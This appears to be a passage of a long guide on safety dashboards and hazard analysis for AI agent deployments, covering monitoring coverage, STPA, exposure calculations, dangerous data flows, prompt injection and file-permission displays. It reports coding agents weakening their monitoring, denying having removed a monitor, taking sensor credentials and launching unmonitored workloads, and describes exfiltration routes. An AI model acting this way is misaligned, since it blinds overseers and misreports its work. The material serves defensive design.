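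In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two agents doing routine coding had weakened the monitoring around them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). In one case, recording continued but alerts no longer reached a person. A single green light for "monitor running" would have been misleading there, so recording and alerting need separate indicators. A dashboard can check the alerting by sending a harmless test alert at intervals and showing when a person last acknowledged one. Alerts also need to reach people quickly. At OpenAI only alerts at the highest severity level page the security team at once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), and neither October case reached that level.

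The coverage display must also use a source that the agents can't change. If it read the monitoring settings from the code an agent was editing, the agent could alter both the work and the evidence. Asking the agent isn't reliable either, since one of the two wrongly denied having removed a monitor. The monitoring for OpenAI's coding tool Codex is better protected because it runs inside the service that handles requests to the model, where the agents can't change it, as SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* explains. However, agents can gain further access. On 19 July they obtained credentials for the security tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to stop the tool from detecting activity, but a coverage display that relied on those sensors alone would no longer have been trustworthy.

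The list of things to monitor also needs an independent source. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. A dashboard that lists only the agents its operators know about would show full coverage while the new workload ran unobserved. Comparing the monitors' records with a list from the platform that starts every workload would reveal the unmonitored one.

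Some monitoring gaps are deliberate, because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring in evaluations of its weaker models. The display therefore has to show each workload's required coverage next to its actual coverage, or operators will learn to ignore the empty cells. Even this comparison might have shown no discrepancy for ExploitGym in early July, since OpenAI began requiring monitoring of such evaluations only after the breach. The company now plans to require a written safety argument about monitoring for every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

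## A hazard analysis of AI deployments

OpenAI worked out which conditions had made the July breach possible only after it happened. A hazard analysis tries to list such conditions in advance, so that a dashboard can monitor them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), published the month before the breach, analyses the hazards of AI coding agents working inside the company that develops them. One of its methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

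Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA and set out the theory behind it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Older methods look for components that might fail. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that these methods miss accidents in which every part works as designed, and treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses a "process model", its current picture of the process, to decide what to do. If the picture is wrong, a sensible decision can cause an accident. At the invented company, for example, the support manager may still believe after 14:00 on Thursday that the assistant can open only one customer's record.

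### Losses and hazardous states

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic AI developer from public documents and treated the whole company as the system to be analysed. They assumed the developer already had common safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring, human code review and isolated environments for some agents.

An STPA analysis starts with the losses that the company wants to avoid. The paper lists six and concentrates on two: losing proprietary information, and losing human control over the company's code or infrastructure. It then identifies eight hazards, the states that could lead to these losses. The examples in this table come from the invented company and the incidents at Cloudflare and OpenAI, not from the paper.

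| Hazard | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task needs | An assistant answering one customer can open every record |
| H-2 | The agent's output goes into use without an effective independent check | Emails leave without approval |
| H-3 | Only programs filter the monitoring data before it reaches a person | Staff read automatic summaries and never the traces |
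| H-4 | Safeguards don't match what the agent can do | OpenAI tested hacking ability without its chain-of-thought monitors |
| H-5 | The task goes beyond what the company has validated the agent for | A support assistant starts looking for duplicate accounts |
| H-6 | The agent acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene | OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets before responders stopped the runs |
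| H-7 | The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Two OpenAI coding agents weakened the monitoring around them |
| H-8 | Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Cloudflare's repair tools depended on systems that had failed |

Identifying several of these hazards means comparing things that companies tend to show on separate screens, such as permissions and tasks, or an agent's speed and its operators' response time. The Thursday state combines H-1 and H-2. The analysis doesn't single out such combinations, and it doesn't rank the hazards because no public data show how often each occurs. Nuclear plants, by contrast, can calculate the risk of having a particular combination of equipment out of service.

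### Control actions and scenarios

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Carlucci and colleagues' diagram shows an oversight team, a software engineer, an AI agent and the company's code. The engineer can stop the agent, give it commands or change its permissions. The oversight team can also stop the agent, or replace its output with a trusted model's. The agent can write code and run system commands.

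The third step is to check whether each of these seven actions could lead to harm if the controller doesn't take it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. This step yielded 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the engineer leaves an agent's permissions unchanged although they exceed what its task requires. In another, the oversight team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful.

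The last step asks why a controller might do this, or why a correct action might have no effect. The authors had a language model draft about 250 scenarios, verified them, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general patterns. Three of the patterns explain how an engineer could leave an agent with excess permissions:

- The information exists but isn't on the engineer's default screen.
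- The screen shows an old value.
- The engineer withdraws the permission, but the agent still holds a stored credential from before the change.

A dashboard designer can fix the first two. The third requires testing the agent's access directly.

Only one pattern describes something that is safe alone but dangerous in combination with the system's existing state. The paper links it to the agent *not* writing code when asked, which looks like an error, because there would then be no new code to combine with that state.

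The analysis also checked companies' published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities. It found a named role that could expand a deployment before a full audit, but none that could pause or restrict one. Companies may have such a role without making it public. The gap was still worth finding, because after its own incident OpenAI had to clarify who could pause a run.

### From a written hazard to a displayed condition

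For each hazard, Carlucci and colleagues wrote one rule for preventing it, one for detecting and correcting it, and one for recovering from any losses. The detection rules are the natural starting point for a dashboard, but a program can check them only if they specify exact data and thresholds. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write such a rule for an agent that manages a calendar. One possible loss is that a meeting moves and nobody tells the other attendees. The paper turns this into a rule a program can check: after every change to an event, the agent's next step must be to email each attendee once.

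**Excess permissions (H-1).** The dashboard needs the agent's effective permissions, its current tasks and a list of the permissions each type of task requires. Any permission outside that list is excess. A more usable warning threshold counts only excess permissions that can change something or reach sensitive data. Under the literal threshold of one excess permission, a GitHub token that gives access to about 40 tools would keep the warning on almost permanently.

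The dashboard has to make the comparison separately for each task. On the Thursday, the assistant needs every customer record to search for duplicate accounts, but only one to answer a customer. If the dashboard pooled the assistant's tasks, it would find no excess permissions. Even a comparison by task misses stored credentials, mistakes in the list of requirements, and permissions that a task needs but that are dangerous together.

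**Feedback filtered only by programs (H-3).** In the monitoring system that Carlucci and colleagues assumed, one model flags suspicious activity, a second stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest, and people review a few dozen cases a week. The dashboard needs the number of cases entering and leaving each stage, and a record of which original traces people have read. The condition could count as true whenever staff haven't recently read a large enough random sample of the discarded cases.

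If 1% of the discarded cases were important, staff who read 30 at random each week would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of finding at least one in a given week, and about a 95% chance over ten weeks (300 cases). A company could therefore require staff to read 300 every ten weeks, although a fault in the filter might go unnoticed for most of that time. This requirement would also miss activity that was never logged, and it would not show whether reviewers understood the traces they opened.

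### Comparing an agent's speed with its operators'

H-6 describes an agent whose "operational velocity" exceeds the "latency" of oversight, but a speed can't be compared with a time. One solution is to calculate how much harm the agent could do before someone stops it.

At the invented company, let r be the number of emails the assistant sends per minute without approval, and k the largest number of customer records that one email could contain. Let T be the number of minutes needed to stop the assistant, including the time to detect the problem, alert someone with the authority to act, make a decision and carry out the stop. The assistant could expose up to r × k × T records. The warning comes on when this number exceeds a limit the company has chosen.

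Suppose detection takes 2 minutes, the alert 10, the decision 5 and the stop 1, so the total time, T, is 18 minutes. The company has set its limit at 150 records, and the assistant sends six emails a minute.

| Thursday | Unapproved emails per minute (r) | Records per email (k) | Possible exposure in 18 minutes | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue off, normal access | 6 | 1 | 108 | Off |
| Queue on, wider access | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | Off |
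| Queue off, wider access | 6 | 50,000 | Every customer, with one email | On |

The warning comes on at 14:00, when the two changes begin to overlap, and stays off for either change alone, as a display of a hazardous combined state should.

Carlucci and colleagues' detection rule for H-6 requires the company to slow the agent down or hold its output. With normal access, slowing works because the assistant could send up to 150 / 18, or about eight, emails a minute without exceeding the limit. With the wider access, even one email would exceed it, so the company would have to hold each email for at least 18 minutes and check it during that time. The company could also turn the queue back on or narrow the access.

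The result depends heavily on T, so the company should measure it, for example by sending test alerts at different hours. An average would hide slow responses at night. The public sources behind the analysis give a delay of about 30 minutes before human review, but that delay starts when the interaction ends. If an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful after ten minutes, a monitor that waits for the session to end could leave the action unreviewed for 8 hours and 20 minutes. An agent sending six emails a minute would send 3,000 in that time.

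This condition doesn't cover harm that the monitor can't recognise, and a leak of a few records a day would stay below the threshold. If no monitor is running, as on ExploitGym from 8 to 18 July, T has no upper limit and the warning should come on automatically. Harm can also continue after the stop, for instance if the refund agent has already read a false note. The formula covers only email, so every other route by which data can leave needs its own calculation.

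### Two catalogues of risk factors

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue written for the Australian government, lists ten risk factors for agents run by a single organisation. It defines a risk factor as a condition that makes failure more likely without being a failure itself, which is looser than STPA's definition of a hazard.

One of the ten, agents working faster than people can review, closely matches H-6. The catalogue also covers a case that the exposure formula misses, in which a reviewer responds on time but approves everything without looking. To detect this, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds a set capacity, the company must slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

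The catalogue also covers relations between agents, which a single-agent diagram can't show. An agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf. Checking each agent separately for excess permissions could miss this, because each might have only the permissions its own tasks need.

Agents can also mislead each other through shared storage. In mid-2025, one agent in the AI Village, a public experiment, invented a list of 93 contacts, and a second agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A dashboard showing where each shared file came from would have helped more than any of the three conditions above.

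In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) sorts 20 failures that engineering managers might face into six groups. One failure is a sequence of tool calls that are each permitted but together have an unintended result. Iyer proposes a warning based on the trace of these calls, so it can appear only after the agent has started. Automatic checks of data paths can find some of these sequences before the agent runs.

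Iyer's most useful addition is naming an owner, a trigger and a person with authority to act for each kind of risk. For a sequence of tool calls, the workflow's owner is responsible and someone must be able to stop the run. Each dashboard condition needs the same three things, or it may produce another alert like OpenAI's on 27 June, which people investigated without stopping anything.

The evidence for this scheme is thin. Iyer scored modelled teams, not real ones, and found five poorly covered failures in teams whose agents act autonomously and none in the other teams. Assigning owners to three neglected areas removed all five. But the model assumed that these areas had no owners, and Iyer says the result depends on this assumption. Three engineering managers found the categories realistic, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the scheme prevents incidents.

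### Hazards that nobody imagined

Analysts can list only the hazards they think of. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) name limited imagination as one reason organisations underestimate risk, since a real system can do more than its designers assumed. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

The defense of STPA is that its fixed questions make omissions easier to see. The published table applies four questions to each of seven actions, and nine of the 28 resulting cells are empty. One of the empty cells is for replacing an agent's output too late, which seems a real omission because the table includes stopping an agent too late. A reader can spot this in minutes, which would be much harder with an unstructured list of worries.

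The July breach is a rough test of the analysis, which predates it. The hazards listed in the analysis include permissions beyond the task, missing safeguards and slow intervention, all of which played a part in the breach. But the four questions apply only to what is in the diagram, and the diagram has no link between agents. The analysis therefore misses the possibility that agents might leave one another messages in a software repository, although its background document mentions the general risk of models discovering unmonitored channels.

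Incidents can fill such gaps if companies keep the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. Language models can also suggest scenarios, but they bring hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and finds that a tampered system description could steer the results. People therefore still need to check the list against the real deployment.

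### When the tools change

A hazard analysis also goes out of date. A new tool can add a data flow, and a new model can immediately make old safeguards inadequate. Carlucci and colleagues warn of slower changes too, as exceptions to permissions accumulate and staff remove alerts that have never caught anything.

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes recording the assumptions behind a safety analysis and monitoring whether they still hold. A Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) lists the steps: identify vulnerabilities, list the existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan what to do when they change. For the exposure warning, the assumptions would include the 18-minute stopping time, the list of tools that can send data out, and the model in use. If any of these changed, the dashboard could mark the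 condition as "needs review" instead of continuing to show green.

Thresholds need the same protection. Leveson describes how the chemical plant at Bhopal in India turned off the refrigeration for a toxic liquid before the 1984 disaster. Someone also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to allow for the warmer liquid, which removed the chance of an early warning. So if an operator raises the limit from 150 records to 50,000, the display should show the old limit, the new one and who approved the change.

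None of this can protect an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as the one behind Cloudflare's query.

### Evidence from other industries

Much of the evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods comes from outside AI. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used STPA on one system and a different older method on each of the other two. One older method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), lists the ways each component could fail. The other, fault tree analysis, starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

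| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

The researchers divided each method's findings by the total for all three, so the shares add up to 100% and don't measure how many requirements every group missed. STPA also took the longest. Per minute, it found about 10% more requirements than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees, so the extra time may explain much of its lead over FMEA.

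Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a study of aircraft wheel brakes in which STPA found hazards that the standard aviation process missed. Leveson led that study, so it is not an independent test of the method. In 2026 Leveson wrote that scientific comparisons with traditional tools were only "beginning".

The applications to AI are inconclusive. Doshi and colleagues analysed only one small agent. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't confirm that the hazards they identified occur in any company. Neither team had a second group analyse the same deployment with another method.

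A company can use more than one method. Fault trees produce "minimum cut sets", the smallest groups of events that together cause an accident, and a dashboard needs to store hazardous combined states in almost the same form. Analysts could use STPA to find conditions such as "approval queue off" and "all records accessible", then use a fault tree to record which of them are dangerous together. The company could test the resulting list on the logs of past incidents, counting how often the warnings would have come on in time and how often they would have been false alarms.

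## Checking for dangerous data flows in AI agents

A program can search any deployment for agents that can read private data, take in text from outsiders and send information out. This dangerous combination is common enough to look for in every deployment, whereas most of what a hazard analysis finds applies to only one company.

### The lethal trifecta

An AI agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out may let a stranger steal that data. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A language model receives the user's request, a web page and a customer's record as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts its owner wrote. A stranger whose text gets into that sequence can try to redirect the agent, an attack for which Willison coined the term "prompt injection".

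Willison thinks the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three parts. Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that a failing grade in security. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts against such a filter has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting through at least once.

People can easily assemble the combination by accident. The Model Context Protocol lets them connect tools from many makers to one agent, and each tool may supply a different part. One GitHub server supplied all three parts, because it could read public issues that anyone can file, open private repositories and publish changes.

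Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions.

Property C is broader than Willison's way out because it also covers changes inside the company. At the invented company, the support assistant reads strangers' email (A) and a customer's record (B). Staff approve its outgoing email, but nobody approves the notes it writes for the refund agent, so a strict reading of the rule would already require a check there. When the manager turns off the approval queue on Thursday at 10:00, the email breaks the rule too. The company had accepted the risk of losing one record for a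 day, but the rule can't account for this because property B doesn't distinguish one record from 50,000. A dashboard therefore also needs the exposure limit from the hazard analysis.

### Cutting a link or guarding it

Meta intended its rule to last until researchers could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Two products released in 2026 take different approaches to the problem.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June, uses fixed rules to limit outbound requests, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Hostile text can still mislead the model, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out.

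Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, judges each action rather than closing off a data flow in advance. Its "auto mode" approves or blocks actions without asking the user, and in August Anthropic made it the default on most plans. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of such attacks is below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the upper limit is about 4%, because there were only 72 scenarios. Willison would like more independent tests, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that looks ordinary.

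Human approval, the main remedy in Meta's rule, stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode in another of Anthropic's tests. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a routine approval request. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. A dashboard should therefore show whether a link has been removed or is only checked, and whether a person or a program checks it.

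### Toxic flow analysis

Willison and Meta leave people to work out which of the three parts an agent has. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, automated this with toxic flow analysis. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out, even if no single action is malicious. Invariant's program draws a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy and sensitive its content is and by whether it could send data out, then searches for toxic flows and scores them.

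The analysis first appeared in a scanner named MCP-scan, which Snyk now offers as Agent Scan. The scanner still looks for toxic flows, either once on request or at regular intervals in the background, and can send its results to a central service. A company that scanned once a day would have a one-in-three chance of catching a connection that lasted eight hours. To catch every such connection, the check has to run whenever connections change, so it needs to be fast.

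### The check as an algorithm

Let the nodes of a directed graph be the deployment's agents, tools and stores, with an arrow from u to v if information can move from u to v. An agent that reads a store has an arrow coming from it, and an agent that writes to a store has an arrow going to it. Three sets of nodes need labels: P for private data, U for content that outsiders can write, and X for channels to the outside. The check has four steps:

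1. Start from every node in P, follow the arrows forward, and mark each node along the way "private".
2. Start from every node in U, follow the arrows forward, and mark each node along the way "untrusted".
3. Start from every node in X, follow the arrows backward, and mark each node along the way "outlet".
4. Flag every agent that has all three marks.

Each search visits every node and arrow at most once. With |V| nodes and |E| arrows, the running time is O(|V| + |E|), so it grows in proportion to the size of the graph. For 100 nodes and 1,000 arrows, the three searches and the final pass take at most 3,400 steps, which an ordinary computer completes in a tiny fraction of a second.

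Invariant Labs points out that an agent may use any combination of its tools, and 40 tools have about a trillion combinations (2^40). The search doesn't have to try each one, because adding a tool can only add arrows to the graph. If the graph with every tool has no flagged agent, no smaller combination has one either.

Step 4 is necessary because an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough to get v, so a graph of single arrows can't represent a result that needs two things together. Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone, if it needs something from each of them. The check handles this for one danger by running separate searches and combining their marks at the end.

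Other dangers depend on other combinations. A leak might require both the approval queue and the bulk-data filter to be off. Spera handles these with rules that take effect only when all their conditions hold. An algorithm takes O(n + mk) time to find everything the rules make possible, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the maximum number of conditions per rule. Updating the result after someone adds or removes a rule takes no longer. Steps with several prerequisites are also common in ordinary work, appearing in 42.6% of the 900 recorded multi-tool tasks that Spera examined.

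### An example with two agents

Suppose the invented company adds two agents. A research agent collects product reviews from the web and writes summaries to a shared notes store. Like the support assistant, it can send only a model number to its search tool. A reminder agent reads customer records and emails people before a repair visit, but takes in nothing from outside.

On Tuesday, the repair team connects the reminder agent to the notes from 09:00 to 17:00 so that its emails can mention a common fault.

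| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent, by its own tools | No | Yes | No |
| Reminder agent, by its own tools | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reminder agent, by the graph after 09:00 | Yes | Yes, through the notes | Yes |

A separate list of the reminder agent's tools would gain one entry, "read notes", which looks harmless because the notes store belongs to the company. The list doesn't show who writes to the store or where they get their text. The graph shows both, and step 2 follows its arrows from the web to the research agent, the notes and then the reminder agent, which now has all three marks. The research agent has two, "untrusted" and "outlet", the second because its notes can influence outgoing email. The check doesn't flag it because no private data flows back to it.

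The reminder agent is exposed from 09:00 even if the research agent reads nothing that day, because the store may already contain hostile text from last month. The exposure may also outlast the connection. If the reminder agent has its own memory, it may copy the text there before 17:00, and the graph would then look safe while the text remained. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which an agent stores a confidential forecast and repeats it in a report three days later. To account for stored text, the company can add the reminder agent's memory to U at 09:00 and keep it there until someone clears the memory.

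### What the operator should see

The display should show the complete path, with the age and purpose of each link. If a warning named only the reminder agent, the operator would have to search for the cause.

| Link | In place since | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Web → research agent | March | Collection of reviews |
| Research agent → notes | March | Sharing of reviews |
| Notes → reminder agent | Tuesday 09:00 | Fault advice in reminders |
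| Customer records → reminder agent | January | All reminders |
| Reminder agent → outgoing email | January | All reminders |

Removing any of the five would break the path. The third is the obvious choice because it is the newest and the company managed without it on Monday. Anyone who had already loaded the notes into the agent's memory would also have to clear that memory.

A program can find these links by removing each link on the path in turn and rerunning the check. It can skip links elsewhere in the graph, since removing one would leave this path intact. A path with five links therefore needs five extra checks.

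Disconnecting the newest link doesn't always break the dangerous combination. If the reminder agent also read customers' replies, untrusted text would still reach it after the operator disconnected the notes. To break the combination by removing just one link, the operator would have to disconnect either the customer records or outgoing email, and removing either one would stop the reminders. The display should show this before the operator acts.

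It also needs the time each link took effect, which may differ from the time someone approved it. For example, Cloudflare's access change reached its database machines gradually.

### Where the labels come from

The search depends on accurate labels, but Agent Scan gets its information about tools from their written descriptions, which may be wrong. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) cite research that found descriptions didn't match the code in 10% to 13% of cases. Their own program traces data through the code by fixed rules and uses a language model only for questions the rules can't settle, such as whether a branch in the code checks a user's privileges.

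Santra and colleagues planted hidden leaks in 14 agents and scored how completely each method reconstructed the route. Their program scored 0.98 out of 1, while language models working alone scored at most 0.90. The models usually found where the data started and where it left, but the steps in between were wrong or incomplete 40% of the time, compared with 7% for the program. Those steps matter for a dashboard because the operator may need to cut one of them. The analysis takes an average of 57 seconds and costs $0.77 per agent, so a company could repeat it whenever a tool's code changes and run the much faster graph search whenever a link changes.

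It works only on Python source code, so it can't inspect a remote service. It marks anything it can't resolve as "unknown", and a dashboard should keep that label visible instead of counting the tool as safe.

Routes by which data can leave the system are particularly easy to miss. Anthropic designed Claude's tool for fetching web pages so that the model couldn't put private data into a URL it had constructed. In July 2026, Willison reported that the model could still reveal personal details by choosing which links to follow on a hostile site. Anthropic has since closed this route. In an earlier case, the approved destinations for another Claude product included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account. Whoever labels a destination therefore has to check who can read the data sent there, as well as who owns the destination.

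### Possible flows and actual flows

The graph contains every path that information could take, including many it never will. When Santra and colleagues analysed 43 real agents that nobody had tampered with, their program found 1,692 distinct paths by which untrusted content could influence a model. That is about 39 per agent, although the agents had only about six tools each.

A second program, which uses a language model, confirmed that 99.4% of the high-severity paths exist in the code. This figure doesn't measure how often data travels along those paths or whether anyone would attack them, so it doesn't show that false alarms are rare in practice. The researchers built working attacks for ten of the more serious findings, which shows that at least some of the warnings matter.

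The count is high because the program makes cautious assumptions. Once untrusted text reaches the model, the program assumes that the text could influence every tool the model can call. It also treats text as untrusted even after code has cleaned it. The simple graph check also raises false alarms because it ignores the order of events. Meta's rule allows an agent to browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A graph that combined both stages would flag this agent, even though it never has all three properties at once. Drawing a separate graph for each stage avoids the false alarm, as long as anything the agent carries over keeps its labels.

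Operators can't keep reviewing 39 permanent warnings for every agent. A company could review the existing paths once, record who accepted each one and why, and alert operators only to new paths. The connection at 09:00 would then stand out. But an accepted path can still be attacked, so its acceptance should expire if the agent gains access to more data or the path gains a new source. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) also ranks paths by risk, using a language model to label the kind of data involved, such as personal details or credentials. Ranking helps operators decide what to review first, but it doesn't reduce the number of paths.

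### Tracking flows as they happen

Another approach is to label the data itself while the agent runs. *SPA* (2026) gives each value one label for secrecy and another for trust. When the agent combines several sources, the result takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them. An email based on a customer's record and a web review would therefore count as both private and untrusted, and a rule could stop the agent from sending it.

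The same rule would stop every harmless reminder that day, since each also draws on a record and the notes. Researchers call this "label creep", in which restrictive labels spread until the agent can do very little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems of different shapes and sizes and found that the loss of usefulness was closely related to the structure of the graph, with correlations as strong as 0.96. Better design reduced the loss but couldn't eliminate it, so they also recommend ways to remove labels when that is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests asking a person to authorise exceptions, which brings back the problem of people approving too readily.

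Existing tracking methods also slow agents down substantially, especially methods that run the model several times, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Tools without labels are another problem, which *APPA* (2026) addresses by listing the unlabelled sources that contributed to a result. An operator could use this list to decide which tools to label next.

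Cai and colleagues' program, NeuroTaint, checks an agent's trace after the run so that it doesn't slow the agent. It looks for text with the same meaning at both ends of a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. If it finds none, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action without the untrusted text. They tried it on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow of this kind. They compared it with FIDES, a method that relies mainly on labelled tool paths.

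| Method | Real flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| NeuroTaint, with Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing its alerts | 179 | 0 |

FIDES raised an alert in 54% of the scenarios with a real flow and 53% of those without one, so in this test the existence of a path was almost no help in telling whether untrusted content had travelled along it. The test was deliberately hard, because many of the harmless scenarios used the same kinds of tools as the harmful ones. FIDES also raised no alerts on four of the 20 agent frameworks. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, and FIDES may be a poor fit for them.

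NeuroTaint's 8% false-alarm rate would still be a burden in daily use, where real attacks are much rarer than in the test. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, ten of which contain a harmful flow. At the measured rates, the operator would receive about nine true alerts and 800 false ones. The rate on routine work may be lower, since most of the 16 false alarms came from scenarios designed to look suspicious. Adding the reviewing model removed all 16, but with only 200 harmless cases tested, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or about 150 false alarms a day.

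Most of the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed had passed through repeated rewording or long-term memory, which weakened the resemblance between the source and the result. The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per unit of the agent's work, but it can't prevent a leak because it starts after the run ends.

Other run-time checks have equally uneven results. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that catch most attacks but also raise alerts on 29.3% of harmless runs. Some products only examine the text that a tool returns for signs of an attack, without following data flows. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that these products' false-alarm rates on harmless tool results ranged from 0% to over 90%. One product, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of the tool results in one test, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks. A company has to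 measure false alarms on its own agents' tool results, because a low false-alarm rate on ordinary text doesn't predict a low rate on tool results.

On the Tuesday, the operator could use both kinds of check. The graph would trigger the warning at 09:00, before any harm. An audit of the traces since then could show whether text from the notes had already influenced an email. If it had, the operator would need to disconnect the notes and find out what had left the company. If the audit found nothing, the operator should still disconnect them, because an audit can miss a real flow and the path would remain open to future ones.

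## Experiments on displays of file permissions

An accurate search for dangerous data flows requires knowing what each agent can read and write. Lists of permissions don't show this directly, because their rules interact. In the 2000s, researchers watched people set file permissions in Windows and tested whether better displays reduced their mistakes.

### Why effective permissions are hard to read

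As with the support assistant, a person can hold a right directly or through a group, and a denial elsewhere can cancel it. In file systems, files can also inherit rules from the folder they are in. A list shows these rules one at a time, so the reader has to work out what the person can do.

*Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) describes Jana, a fictional teaching assistant who belongs to two groups. A rule for one group allows reading and writing a file, and a rule for the other denies both. In Windows, the denial overrides the permission, so Jana can't open the file. If an administrator then adds a rule that allows Jana by name, the permissions window shows her with both rights, but she still can't open the file because the group's denial also overrides her personal permission. To give her access,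 the administrator has to take her out of the second group or remove its denial. Leaving the group might change her access to other files, and removing the denial might give other members access to this one.

A rule that denies access doesn't always override one that allows it, though. If one rule denies Lance a folder and another allows his group to read a file inside it, Windows follows the rule about the file because it is more specific. An administrator who learned from Jana's case that denials override other rules would get Lance's case wrong. Windows XP could show the combined result, but only after three mouse clicks, and many people never looked at it.

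### The Salmon experiment

Maxion and Reeder (2005), in *Improving user-interface dependability through mitigation of human error*, compared the Windows XP permissions window with Salmon, an interface they had designed to replace it. Windows XP showed the rules, the group memberships and the resulting permissions on separate screens. Salmon showed them together, so a person changing the access of Jana, a user in two groups, could see both groups and the combined effect of their rules.

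In the laboratory study, people using Salmon successfully completed up to four times as many tasks and worked nearly three times as fast. They also made up to 94% fewer goal errors. A person makes a goal error when they never set out to do something the task requires, such as checking Jana's other groups. Unlike someone who ticks the wrong box, they do everything they meant to do and believe the job is finished. The "up to" figures are for the tasks on which Salmon helped most, so its average benefit was smaller.

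### The Expandable Grids experiment

*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) replaces the list of rules with a matrix. People and groups run along the top, files and folders run down the side, and a coloured square shows whether a person can use a file after the computer combines all the rules. Users can expand or collapse both axes to see more or less detail, and click a square to change the permission.

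The participants were 36 engineering undergraduates, half of whom used the Grid and half Windows XP. None had worked as a system administrator, according to Endert (2009), in *Visualization*. They did 20 tasks, two of them for training. The other 18 covered nine types of task, each done once with a small set of permissions and once with a large set. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) gives the share of participants who got each task right. The "Memogate" task simulated a real case of improper access to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's files.

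| Task | Small set: Grid | Small set: Windows | Large set: Grid | Large set: Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View permissions, simple | 89% | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| View permissions, complex | 94% | 17% | 100% | 39% |
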